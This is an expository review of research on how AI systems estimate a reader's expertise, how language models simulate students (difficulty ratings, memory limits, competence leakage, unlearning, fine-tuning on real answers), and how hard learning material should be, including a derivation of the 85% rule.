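Liu, Li and Briskin (2026), in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, propose that an explanation should carry an audience model, a model of the people a communicator wants to reach. In one example, a journalist who wants to explain a finding that coffee may lower the risk of type 2 diabetes describes the intended readers, perhaps by occupation, education and familiarity with the topic, or through a persona (an invented person who represents a group). The system prepares different accounts for the general public, health professionals and researchers, then revises its model of each reader based on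 the questions they ask and the details they request.

A reader who asks what insulin does reveals almost as much about what they know as one who fails a test question about it. If a reader doesn't ask, they may already know, or they may not have noticed that it matters. For example, the adult who misreads "95% effective" has no reason to ask about a placebo group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence may be too thin for reliable conclusions, and that asking readers directly would interrupt them. Their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test a system.

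They also doubt that the memory features of current chat assistants can serve as audience models, because these features may not distinguish what users know from what they misunderstand. An assistant might store that someone discussed vaccine efficacy at length last month, but that person could have learned what the 95% means or repeated the misreading throughout.

*RecQuest* (2025) describes three ways for a language model to estimate a user's knowledge from a conversation with a system that recommends products or other items. The model can judge the whole transcript at once, or list the specialist phrases that the user introduced and judge from those. It can also update its estimate after each turn without ever lowering it. This rule is meant to keep the estimate stable, but a user who pastes in one technical phrase may keep the higher rating even if their later messages show confusion.

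### How well assistants infer expertise

Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, tested several kinds of evidence for estimating a user's expertise. Their 40 participants, mostly university students, used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. They wrote 1,270 queries and rated their own expertise for each one on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The table shows the average gap between the estimates and these ratings.

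| Evidence for the estimate | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Personal profile, such as demographics and attitudes | 1.25 |
| Earlier queries and replies in the session | 1.31 |
| Personal details gathered from the dialogue | 1.16 |
| Typing rhythm, with ten rated examples from the same user | 0.79 |
| Wording of the query, with the same kind of examples | 0.49 |
| Wording and typing rhythm together, with the same kind of examples | 0.40 |

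About half of the queries came from self-described novices. A system that labelled every query "novice" would have had an average error of about 0.95 over the whole collection, lower than that of the methods based on profiles or conversation history.

The combined method did well partly because experts typed technical terms faster and more evenly than beginners. One user wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling." From the wording alone, the model classified this as a novice's request for an overview, but the fluent typing of the technical terms pointed to an expert, which matched the user's own rating. However, the method kept most of its improvement over the other methods without typing data, and the ten rated examples may account for much of that improvement. Accuracy fell when the examples came from other people, as they would have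 to for a new user.

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, argue that an assistant should ask users questions to gauge their expertise. In their tests, GPT-4o often gave different estimates of a user's expertise when it processed the same query again. Methods that asked no questions chose the correct level out of five 16% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Cao and Huang's system first asks the user an average of 1.2 questions, about things like what they know of the topic and how they would reason about it. Its accuracy was 77% to 87% with simulated users and 56% to 77% with human participants.

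These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The queries came from existing collections of exam questions, and the researchers assigned the levels separately, so the wording could hardly reveal the level. The human participants were also acting a part, following a list of concepts that someone at their assigned level should know. Real users choose their own words, and some misjudge what they know. Still, the same problem occurs when someone copies a query from a website, and one good question may be enough to reveal that person's level.

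The simplest question is how much the user already knows. In a follow-up by Park and colleagues, 16 returning participants rated their satisfaction with a chatbot's answers at 3.59 out of 5 when it ignored their expertise, 4.01 when it used their own rating of it, and 3.98 when it used an estimate based on their typing. Asking people therefore satisfied them about as well as monitoring their typing. Neither the expertise ratings nor the satisfaction ratings measure comprehension, though.

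### Age, dialect and typing rhythm

Typing rhythm can help identify a person, and it also depends on tiredness, the keyboard and any condition that affects the hands. Park and colleagues warn that their method could therefore threaten privacy and underrate people with motor impairments. They suggest processing the data on the user's own device and sharing as little of it as possible. If asking the user directly works equally well, a developer may not need to collect the data.

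A reader's stated age is a fair starting point for guessing what they know. Ten-year-olds are less likely than adults to know what a placebo is, so ignoring their age would produce worse explanations for most of them. The argument is much weaker for dialect, because how people speak or spell is poor evidence of whether they understand what a comparison group is. Hooshyar and colleagues cite research that found gender bias in language models' feedback to students, and other work in which the models had difficulty assessing multilingual writing.

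Suppose a system using Bayesian knowledge tracing gives one reader a prior of 0.40 and another, because of her dialect, a prior of 0.10. After each reader gives two correct answers, their estimates are 0.95 and 0.81. A third correct answer raises the second reader's estimate to 0.96, so she has had to answer one extra question because of the unfair prior. But if the system simplifies its explanations and never asks her anything, she has no way to correct the estimate.

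Test questions can also be unfair when their wording is unfamiliar to one group. That group may do worse on a question than other people with the same understanding, and the Rasch model would then underestimate the group's ability. Test designers look for such questions by comparing people from different groups who have the same total score. A chat assistant that infers expertise in the background has no total score, but its developers can still check its estimates by rewriting the same query in several dialects. They can also let users see and correct what it has stored about them.

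## Using a language model to stand in for the reader

Suppose a developer wants to know how many adults will misread "The vaccine is 95% effective", but has no adults to test. She could show a language model the question about the town of 10,000 and ask how hard adults would find it, as she might ask an experienced teacher. Or she could use the model as a simulated reader, which means having it answer as a particular kind of person would. She could tell it to answer as an adult who hasn't studied statistics, repeat this a few hundred times, and count how often the answer is 500.

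A rating takes fewer requests than a simulated reader, only one per question. A simulated reader can provide more information, because its wrong answers may show where people go wrong, and researchers can fit the Rasch model to all its answers as if they came from real people. Exam boards record how many students get each question right, so researchers can check both methods against real results.

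### Asking how hard a question is

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to rate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from four exams. They supplied the correct answer with each question, so the models didn't have to solve them. The human difficulty values came from real test-takers, including over 300 medical students for each medical question. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the human values, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

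| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Better models gave better ratings only up to a point. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, averaged 0.04, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.24 and GPT-4o 0.40. GPT-4.1 had the highest average. GPT-5 was the best of the 21 models on the medical questions, but on mathematics it scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.40.

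Most ratings fell in a narrow range near the easy end of the scale, so the models overestimated the students. The stronger models' ratings also resembled one another more than they resembled the students' results. This limits what developers can gain by averaging several models' ratings, because averaging only cancels errors that differ from model to model. On SAT mathematics, combining the 14 best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models then lowered it. On the medical exam, adding weaker models lowered the correlation almost immediately.

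Li and colleagues also told each model to rate the questions with a weak, an average or a strong student in mind. Averaging these three ratings with the original one usually helped, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and the mean across all the models from 0.28 to 0.35. Any single instruction could make the ratings better or worse, so Li and colleagues attribute the gain from averaging to random variation cancelling out. Even a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the questions' ranks.

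### When the models take the exam

A model's own mistakes might be better evidence of difficulty than its ratings. To test this, Li and colleagues hid the answers, had all 21 models take the exams, and fitted the Rasch model to the results as if the models were a class of students. The resulting difficulties correlated with the human ones at 0.13 on the medical exam, about 0.30 on the two language exams and 0.39 on mathematics. These correlations are worse than those for the better models' ratings but nearly identical to the average in the table, though Li and colleagues describe them as worse than the ratings.

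The main problem was that the models made too few mistakes. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, over 90% of the models solved 70%. When nearly every model gets two questions right, the models' answers can't show which is harder.

Telling the models to answer as a weak student hardly helped. It usually changed a model's score by less than one percentage point, and sometimes the score rose. GPT-4.1 got 88.8% of the SAT reading and writing questions right with no role and 91.5% as a weak student. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, but the business students in the earnings experiment did ignore part of what they knew.

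Li and colleagues then asked whether the ratings predicted the models' own errors. They calculated how often a model had rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. Guessing would give 0.50, the average was 0.56, and GPT-5 did best with 0.67. They conclude that models lack insight into their own limits. The evidence is indirect, because the ratings were about students and the models had the correct answers in front of them. A model might do better if asked directly whether it was likely to get a question wrong.

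### Simulated classrooms

Other researchers have had much better results from simulated students. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests students across the United States. For each question, they simulated a class in which 25% of students were below the basic level, 35% were at the basic level, 25% were proficient and 15% were advanced. A language model answered once for each student, and its instructions stated that student's level.

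The correlation between the simulated and real shares of pupils who got a question right reached as high as 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth and 0.82 for twelfth. The models did poorly when asked directly what percentage of pupils would succeed. Giving the simulated pupils different first names from a range of genders and ethnic groups improved the results, though Acquaye and colleagues don't know why. Longer and more varied prompts may simply produce more varied answers.

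The correlations Acquaye and colleagues report are the best from many combinations of model, class size and naming scheme, so a new set of questions would probably give somewhat lower ones. The questions and pupils' results are also on a public website, so the models' training data may have included them. Even so, the gap between these correlations and those of Li and colleagues is large. One likely reason is that Acquaye and colleagues used fairly small open models, several of which got at least a fifth of the questions wrong when they weren't given a role to play. Another is that they combined many separate answers to each question, whereas Li and colleagues combined four ratings.

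### Telling a model to be ten years old

Children's reading questions are a harder test of simulation than mathematics problems, because even small models can answer nearly all of them. In mathematics, a small model can fail because the problem is too hard for it. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used about 71,800 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six. Each pupil read some of 156 texts and answered some of 750 questions, all of them true-or-false, multiple-choice or tick-the-boxes.

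Balog and Bakken split the school classes into two halves. Pupils in the half used as the standard got 68.7% of their questions right, and pupils in the other got 66.1%. The researchers then told six language models to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, adding that the student might not always be right. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, and the others between 95.6% and 98.5%. Writing the instructions in Norwegian didn't bring the models' scores down to the pupils' level.

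Real pupils' scores also varied widely, whereas nearly all the simulated ones were close to perfect. Random guessing scored only 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than that of any of the six models.

### A limit on memory

Balog and Bakken's remedy is to restrict how much of the text the simulated pupil can use:

1. They set a capacity, which is the number of facts the pupil can hold in mind. Psychologists estimate that adults can hold about four items in working memory and that ten-year-olds can hold the same number or fewer.
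2. The model receives the text and writes down that many facts in its own words, without answering any questions. In one version, which represents a child who reads the text once, it picks four facts before it gets the question. In the other, which represents a child who searches the text for the answer, it gets the question first and picks two facts.
3. The program deletes the text from the model's input.
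4. The model receives the facts and the question, and has to answer from those facts alone as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would.

Suppose the text is a news story about the vaccine trial. The simulated pupil might keep four facts: the vaccine is 95% effective, 36,000 people took part, the trial lasted several months, and the company will now ask for approval. If the question is how many people in the placebo group fell ill, the pupil has to guess.

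The table compares two of the models' results with those of the pupils in the standard half. The spread figure is 0 if two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The last column shows how well each model's share of correct answers to each question correlated with the pupils' share.

| Source of the answers | Gap in average score (points) | Difference in spread | Correlation across questions |
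|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| GPT-5.4, role only | 28.7 | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| GPT-5.4, one reading, four facts | 12.9 | 0.188 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5.4, search, two facts | 27.1 | 0.618 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, role only | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one reading, four facts | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
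| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, search, two facts | 23.8 | 0.470 | 0.454 |

With a single reading and four facts, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite comes within about three points of the pupils' average, and its spread of scores is fairly similar to theirs. But it doesn't get the same questions wrong. If pupils fail the first three of ten questions and a simulated pupil fails the last three, both score seven, so comparing total scores would show no difference. The difficulty of each question correlates at 0.895 between two groups of real pupils, but at no more than 0.46 between any simulated group and real pupils.

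Random guessing reached a correlation of 0.41, higher than 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method that Balog and Bakken tested, including every one in which the model read the text only once. The likely reason is the format of the questions. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but very rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes, and the pupils also found the tick-box questions much harder. Even the best simulated correlation, 0.455, could therefore largely reflect question format rather than which passages confuse children. Comparing questions of the same format would be a better test.

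Balog and Bakken also tried simpler ways of lowering the scores. When they flipped correct answers at random until the average matched the pupils', the correlation across questions fell to nearly zero. When they told two models to answer as a below-average student, the instruction had little effect on one of them. Keeping a random set of facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones. The improvement therefore seems to come from removing information, and there is no sign that the model keeps the facts a child would remember.

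The limit also leaves the model's general knowledge intact. Suppose a simulated adult remembers only that 2% of the town would fall ill without the vaccine and that the vaccine is 95% effective. A capable model will still work out that about 10 people fall ill, because it has learned what efficacy means. A real adult who answers 500 remembers the same two facts but misunderstands the efficacy figure. Balog and Bakken claim only that limiting the amount of information brings the results closer to those of real pupils.

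### Keeping a misconception in conversation

A simulated pupil who has to talk to a teacher can fail in more ways than one who only answers test questions. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated children that teachers practise with. One of them, Raphael, is in third grade and always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so he works out 325 − 74 as 351 instead of 251. A teacher asked him how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. Raphael's method would produce 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295.

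Xu and colleagues call this competence leakage, meaning that a simulated reader shows knowledge or reasoning that the person it stands for would lack. In another example, the simulated Raphael told the teacher he had probably gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time, but a child who still had this misconception would not recognize it as a mistake.

The researchers examined 130 conversations containing 3,339 replies from simulated pupils. People had already found 488 replies that broke the pupil's profile. In the subtraction task, 67% of these showed too much knowledge of the subject and 12% showed too much awareness of the pupil's own errors. In a first-grade addition task, the figures were 37% and 8%, so leakage accounted for less than half of the problems. In the rest, the pupil failed to do something it should have been able to do, or broke its profile in some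 other way. The researchers chose these conversations because each contained at least one reply that broke the profile, so the study can't show how often leakage happens in general.

They then took cases of leakage from two of the tasks and asked several models the same teacher's question again. The table shows how often replies from GPT-5.3-chat, the OpenAI model that produced the original leaks, broke the profile.

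| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | Identifying a substance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, as part of the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Leakage was more common after a conversation than without one, which suggests that testing a simulated pupil with single questions will miss some of its failures. But the two middle rows recreate the exact situations in which this model had already leaked, so high figures are expected there. Those replayed conversations may also contain earlier slips that the model continues. The last row is less affected by both problems, and it shows a smaller increase over a single question, of 8 and 12 percentage points.

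A good simulated pupil should also be able to learn. Do and colleagues tested whether simulated pupils give up a mistake for the right reason. Suppose a pupil answers 63 to 82 − 25, having subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The teacher can respond with targeted feedback that addresses this error, with misaligned feedback that addresses a different error, or with generic feedback that says only that the answer is wrong. The researchers measured how often the simulated pupil then switched to the correct answer, and combined the three rates into a score:

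score = (rate after targeted feedback) − ½ × (rate after misaligned feedback + rate after generic feedback)

On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback. This gives it a score of 0.10. Five of the seven models scored 0.02 or less because they switched over 90% of the time whatever the teacher said. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made almost no difference.

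The difficulty of inferring the misconception from the wrong answer can't fully explain the result. In a further experiment, each model first explained its wrong answer. The stronger models often gave an explanation that fitted the misconception well, but still abandoned it after any correction. Do and colleagues conclude that the models solve the problem afresh as soon as they receive a hint that something is wrong.

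Training improved the results considerably. Do and colleagues wrote rules for how a pupil should react to each kind of feedback, had GPT-4o-mini generate thousands of examples, and trained two small models on them. The score for one of these, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a more varied set. Models trained on one set of problems also improved on the other. However, the examples reflect how the researchers think a pupil should behave. Real pupils sometimes find their own mistake when a teacher says only "try again", but a simulated pupil that does this gets a lower score.

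### Specifying or erasing knowledge

Developers could start by stating what the simulated person knows. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose specifying every simulated student's knowledge, the sources of its errors and how both change with teaching. They rank specifications on five levels, from E0, where the developer defines nothing, to E4, where the student's knowledge and learning are fitted to data from real people. The prompt "Act like a fifth-grader" is close to E0. Raphael's profile is much more explicit and resembles E3, where stable misconceptions cause the errors.

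Yuan and colleagues offer an argument and a classification but no experiment. The results for Raphael suggest that a specification is useful but not sufficient. A reviewer needs the profile to recognise 295, a correct answer, as a failure, but the model gave that answer even with the profile in its instructions.

Another approach is to remove the knowledge from the model. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), Song, Guo and Lin worked with 2,074 multiple-choice questions on Python programming. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to shift its probabilities from correct answers to plausible wrong ones on selected topics, while keeping its performance on the other topics. The original model answered about 85% of questions correctly. Its score fell to about 75% when the researchers used 10% of the questions on the selected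 topics for unlearning, and to below 50% when they used 40%.

The model could also relearn. Before it was taught, it wrongly said that one Python error-handling command hides the original error from attackers. After feedback from another language model and further training, it correctly said that the command links the new error to the original one, which helps with debugging. Because the model's ability changed, a human tutor could tell whether their teaching had worked.

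Song and colleagues report that unlearning produces more novice-like behaviour than prompting, but their graphs compare unlearning only with the unmodified model, and they leave a comparison with prompting to future work. They also have no data from real beginners. A model that has lost half its knowledge of Python may not lack the same knowledge as beginners or make the same errors. The same problem applies to attempts to make a model's word predictions less superhuman by erasing facts.

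### Training on real people's answers

Developers can use records of real people's answers to learn which mistakes people make, instead of guessing. *SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used about 85,000 human-marked short answers that some 63,000 American sixth-graders gave to 49 reading questions, as well as students' solutions to 50 programming problems. It estimated student abilities and question difficulties with a statistical model related to the Rasch model.

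Scarlatos and colleagues first trained a language model to produce a student's actual answer from the question and the student's ability. The answers sounded like students', but their quality didn't always match the ability in the prompt, so they added a second round of training with pairs of real answers to the same question. For example, if a student of low ability is more likely to give an answer that earned no marks than one that earned full marks, the training favours the weaker answer.

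To estimate the difficulty of a new question, the system generates thousands of answers at different ability levels, marks them with another language model, and fits the statistical model to the marks. Scarlatos and colleagues report that this predicted difficulty better than existing methods on both collections. The method needs many real answers to similar questions, but none to the new one.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate individual learners in *StudentSim*, whereas SMART simulates a population. They train Qwen3 4B on records from 100 or 200 learners in one subject, then continue training a separate copy on the records of each person they want to simulate. This took about 1,000 records for each chess player, 153 for each mathematics student and 73 for each learner of English.

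The first measure in the table is how well a simulation matches the learner's responses. In chess and mathematics, this is the share of moves or answers it predicts correctly. In English, it is how closely the errors in the simulation's essays resemble the learner's. The second measure is how often the simulation corrects a wrong response after a tutor's guidance.

| Subject and people simulated | Match to the person, GPT-5.4 | Match to the person, StudentSim | Corrected after guidance, GPT-5.4 | Corrected after guidance, StudentSim |
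|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (30) | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing (15) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics (15) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

StudentSim has a clear lead in matching chess players but only a small one in the other two subjects. The figures for guidance are harder to interpret. They measure whether the simulation reaches the right answer, but a real student might well have remained confused. A language model wrote the guidance for chess and mathematics, so there are no records of the real players and students responding to it. The guidance was also always relevant, so a simulated student that accepted every correction, as most of those tested by Do and colleagues did, would score very well.

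Yang and colleagues also used the chess simulation to train an AI tutor, rewarding it when its advice led the simulated player to a better move. Chess players judged 90.5% of its explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 in the role of the student. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the explanations taught, the first tutor scored 3.31 and the second 3.08. Part of this advantage may come from other parts of StudentSim's reward, which also included checks on teaching style and on whether the explanation described the board correctly. The study did not measure whether learners improved.

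*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar training for different levels of ability. It calls the correlations between predicted and real difficulties encouraging, particularly for Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but warns against relying on such predictions when the stakes are high. A school could use them to discard unsuitable practice questions, but shouldn't use them to set a final exam without trying the questions on real pupils.

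### Whether more capable models simulate better

These studies seem to disagree about whether a more capable model makes a better simulated reader, partly because they gave the models different tasks.

| Study | Task | Results for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Rate the difficulty of questions | Better up to GPT-4.1, then worse for GPT-5 |
| Acquaye and colleagues | Answer as a pupil at one of four levels | Often worse |
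| Balog and Bakken | Answer as a fifth-grader | Scores further above the pupils' |
| Do and colleagues | React to feedback on a wrong answer | Less sensitive to what the feedback said |
| Xu and colleagues | Follow a detailed profile in conversation | Generally less leakage |

An instruction such as "answer as a fifth-grader" doesn't specify which mistakes to make, so a strong model usually solves the problem and reports the solution. A weak model gets some questions wrong anyway, and these may overlap with the ones pupils get wrong. Its own errors then provide part of the simulation, at least in subjects where the same problems are hard for both.

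Raphael's profile, by contrast, describes exactly how he subtracts. To stay in character, a model has to apply his unusual procedure to new numbers and ignore the correct answer. More capable models are generally better at following complicated instructions like these. However, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversation when it reasoned longer before replying, possibly because it had more opportunity to work out the correct answer.

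Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B solved almost the same share of the questions, 83% and 81%, but their correlations with real eighth-graders were 0.72 and 0.44. Acquaye and colleagues attribute Gemma's success to its weaker mathematics, but something else about the two families of models must matter, such as how their developers trained them to follow instructions.

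Do and colleagues measured a model's capability by how often it switched to the correct answer after generic feedback. Their score subtracts half of that rate, so a model that ranks as more capable will tend to score lower simply because of the arithmetic. Xu and colleagues' comparison has the opposite bias, against one older model. They chose cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which puts it at a disadvantage against newer models that weren't used to select the cases.

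Capability also matters less once a developer has suitable records. StudentSim's models are far smaller than GPT-5.4 but matched individual people better in all three subjects, though each model works in only one subject. A newspaper that wants to know how its readers will interpret "95% effective" has no such records. But it could ask a few dozen readers about the town of 10,000 and check whether the simulated readers answer 500 about as often as the real ones.

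## Choosing how hard the content should be

The easiest accurate account of the vaccine trial is probably "The vaccine works very well." Even the ten-year-old can follow it, but it won't help anyone work out how many people in the town of 10,000 will fall ill. A writer can nearly always make a text easier by leaving out the difficult parts, but these are often the parts the reader needs. A system that makes everything as easy as possible will omit too much, so it needs a target difficulty that depends on the text's purpose as well as its reader.

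A patient who has to decide about the vaccine this afternoon needs an explanation she can use at once. She may never need it again, so the system should do the arithmetic and tell her that about 10 people in a town like hers would fall ill instead of 200. A student with an exam next month should do the arithmetic himself, even if he gets it wrong at first, because he will have to do it without help in the exam.

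A newspaper reader can stop at any paragraph, and nobody checks afterwards whether she understood. The article has to hold her attention until she has read what matters, and leave her with a correct belief. If 100,000 people read it and 15% misunderstand the main point, 15,000 people hold a false belief without knowing it. A teacher might accept the same failure rate in a practice exercise, because the pupils soon find out which answers were wrong.

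### Which difficulties are worth keeping

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave teachers one of the best-known answers to how hard a lesson should be. His zone of proximal development covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Suppose two adults give the same wrong answer, 500, to the question about the town. After a hint about the placebo group, one works out the right answer and the other is still lost. The question is inside the first adult's zone and outside the second's.

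The psychologist Robert Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties concerns the kind of difficulty more than the amount. Spreading practice over several weeks makes each session harder because the learner has forgotten some of the material, but the effort of recalling it improves long-term memory. Small print also makes a text harder to read, but it doesn't make the reader think about its content.

Even a well-chosen difficulty can fail to help. A pretest, for example, asks people questions about a text before they read it. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, review studies in which a pretest helped people answer new questions no more than extra reading time did, and others in which it made them do worse on those questions. One likely reason is that readers look for the answers to the pretest and neglect the rest of the text. This is a serious drawback if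 comprehension means being able to answer new questions.

Psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory starts from the small capacity of working memory. The material itself imposes intrinsic load. To understand "95% effective", for example, a reader has to keep two groups in mind and compare them. Poor presentation, such as putting the 8 cases in the first paragraph and the 162 in a table at the end, adds extraneous load, which a writer can remove. Intrinsic load is harder to reduce, but a system can explain what a placebo is before it describes the trial, so that the reader doesn't have to learn both at once. *Rethinking pre-training* describes this as useful for novices and possibly redundant for experts.

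Redundant help can make a text harder to learn from. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* reviews several studies in which readers who knew little about a subject understood it more deeply from a more elaborated text, while readers who knew enough did better with a less elaborated one. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that experts still have to process the extra sentences and match them to what they already know. For example, a statistician who has to read three paragraphs explaining control groups may miss the confidence interval in the fourth.

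A system can use the effect to decide which way to adjust its help as a learner gains expertise, but not when to adjust it. *The influence of the order and congruency* points out that the original version of the idea doesn't specify how expertise changes the effect of a teaching method, only that information becomes redundant relative to what the learner knows. Some help can also harm learners regardless of their skill. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* compared the strongest and weakest quarters of its pupils and found no convincing sign that the harm depended on skill.

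### Deriving the 85% rule

None of these accounts specifies how often a learner should fail. *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) derives a rate for one simple kind of learning.

Suppose a learner has to sort pictures into cats and dogs. Each picture has an easiness, Δ, which is its distance from the borderline between the two. The learner's impression of the picture is Δ plus random noise, and the learner makes a mistake when the noise pushes that impression across the borderline. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the learner's precision is β = 1/σ, and

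error rate = Φ(−βΔ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Learning means raising β. Wilson and colleagues assume a learner that works by gradient descent, as most neural networks do, which means that it adjusts itself in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest. The speed of learning then depends on how much a small rise in β would lower the error rate:

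−∂(error rate)/∂β = Δ × φ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. To find the easiness that makes this as large as possible, differentiate it with respect to Δ and set the result to zero:

φ(βΔ) × (1 − β²Δ²) = 0, so βΔ = 1

The best error rate is therefore Φ(−1), or about 16%. This means about 84% accuracy, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%. If the pictures are much easier than this, the learner makes few errors for extra precision to remove. If they are very close to the borderline, the learner is nearly guessing, and a little more precision barely helps. As β rises, the best Δ falls in inverse proportion, so the pictures should get harder while the error rate stays the same.

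The same formula gives the speed of learning at other success rates, for a learner of a given precision.

| Success rate | Speed of learning, compared with the best |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 89% |
| 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 26% |

Learning speed stays within about a tenth of its peak when the learner gets between 75% and 90% of answers right, so a system with a rough estimate of the learner's ability can still do well. Keeping the difficulty fixed throughout slows learning far more. At a constant error rate, precision grows with the square root of time, but at a constant difficulty it grows only with the square root of the *logarithm* of time, because the learner soon stops making mistakes.

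Wilson and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of two neural networks and a model of how monkeys learn to judge the direction of moving dots. One of the networks sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, or into small and large. Its accuracy on new digits peaked when its training accuracy was at or near 85%, and varied by around 10% across the training accuracies tested.

### What the rule leaves out

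The 85% figure depends on the assumptions. With Laplacian or Cauchy noise, which produce extreme values more often, the best accuracy for learning is 82% or 75% respectively. Wilson and colleagues didn't work out the figure for more than two options. They also point out that a learner with perfect memory who updates by Bayes's theorem would learn the same from a set of examples in any order, so starting with the easy ones wouldn't help.

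Wilson and colleagues give only indirect evidence about people. They cite research in which people free to choose their own tasks picked ones of intermediate difficulty, and other work in which people felt most absorbed by tasks they rated as moderately hard. Neither finding shows that people learn fastest at 85% accuracy. They ran no experiment on people and left that test to future work.

A developer who still wants to use the figure can convert it to the Rasch scale, on which the gap between ability and difficulty determines the chance of success:

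ability − difficulty = ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

For an adult with an ability of 0, the system should look for questions with a difficulty of about −1.73. The question about the town has a difficulty of 1, so it is much too hard. The system might do better to start by telling the reader that 162 people fell ill in one group and 8 in the other, and asking which group got the vaccine.

This conversion doesn't account for guessing. In a task with two options, someone who knows nothing still gets about half the answers right. A person who scores 85% might therefore know 70% of the answers and guess the rest, getting half of those right. On questions that nobody can guess, a 70% success rate corresponds to a gap of 0.85, half the gap for 85%. This correction is rough, because the learner in the derivation has a blurred impression of every picture rather than either knowing the answer or guessing,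 but it suggests that the target for open questions could be considerably harder.

The rule also assumes that the learner gets feedback, since mistakes speed up learning here by leading to corrections. The patient and the newspaper reader get no feedback, so a 15% failure rate doesn't help them learn. The writer should aim to get as close to complete success as possible without dropping the content these readers need.

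### Confusion that helps

Feeling confused is different from getting an answer wrong, and some psychologists think confusion itself can help people learn. D'Mello and Graesser (2014) trace it to events such as contradictions, anomalies and impasses, which make people notice that something doesn't fit. Their *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning* proposes a model in which a confused learner who works the problem out becomes engaged again, while one who doesn't gets frustrated and eventually bored.

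Testing this requires causing confusion on purpose. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues had students discuss scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In one of the studies, people who took a diet pill lost 10 pounds in a month, while people who took nothing lost no weight. The flaw is that the second group should have taken a dummy pill. The two characters were both right about such a flaw, were both wrong, or contradicted each other, and then asked the human student to decide. Students reported more confusion in some of the conditions with false statements, but contradictions improved learning only when they had confused the student.

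Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, repeated the experiment with 32 students and made both characters fellow students. Each student went through all four conditions, then looked for flaws in new studies that closely resembled the ones they had discussed. The table shows how often they found the flaw.

| What the characters said | Less confused | More confused |
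|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| The woman was right, the man wrong | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| The man was right, the woman wrong | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Both were wrong | 0.50 | 0.22 |

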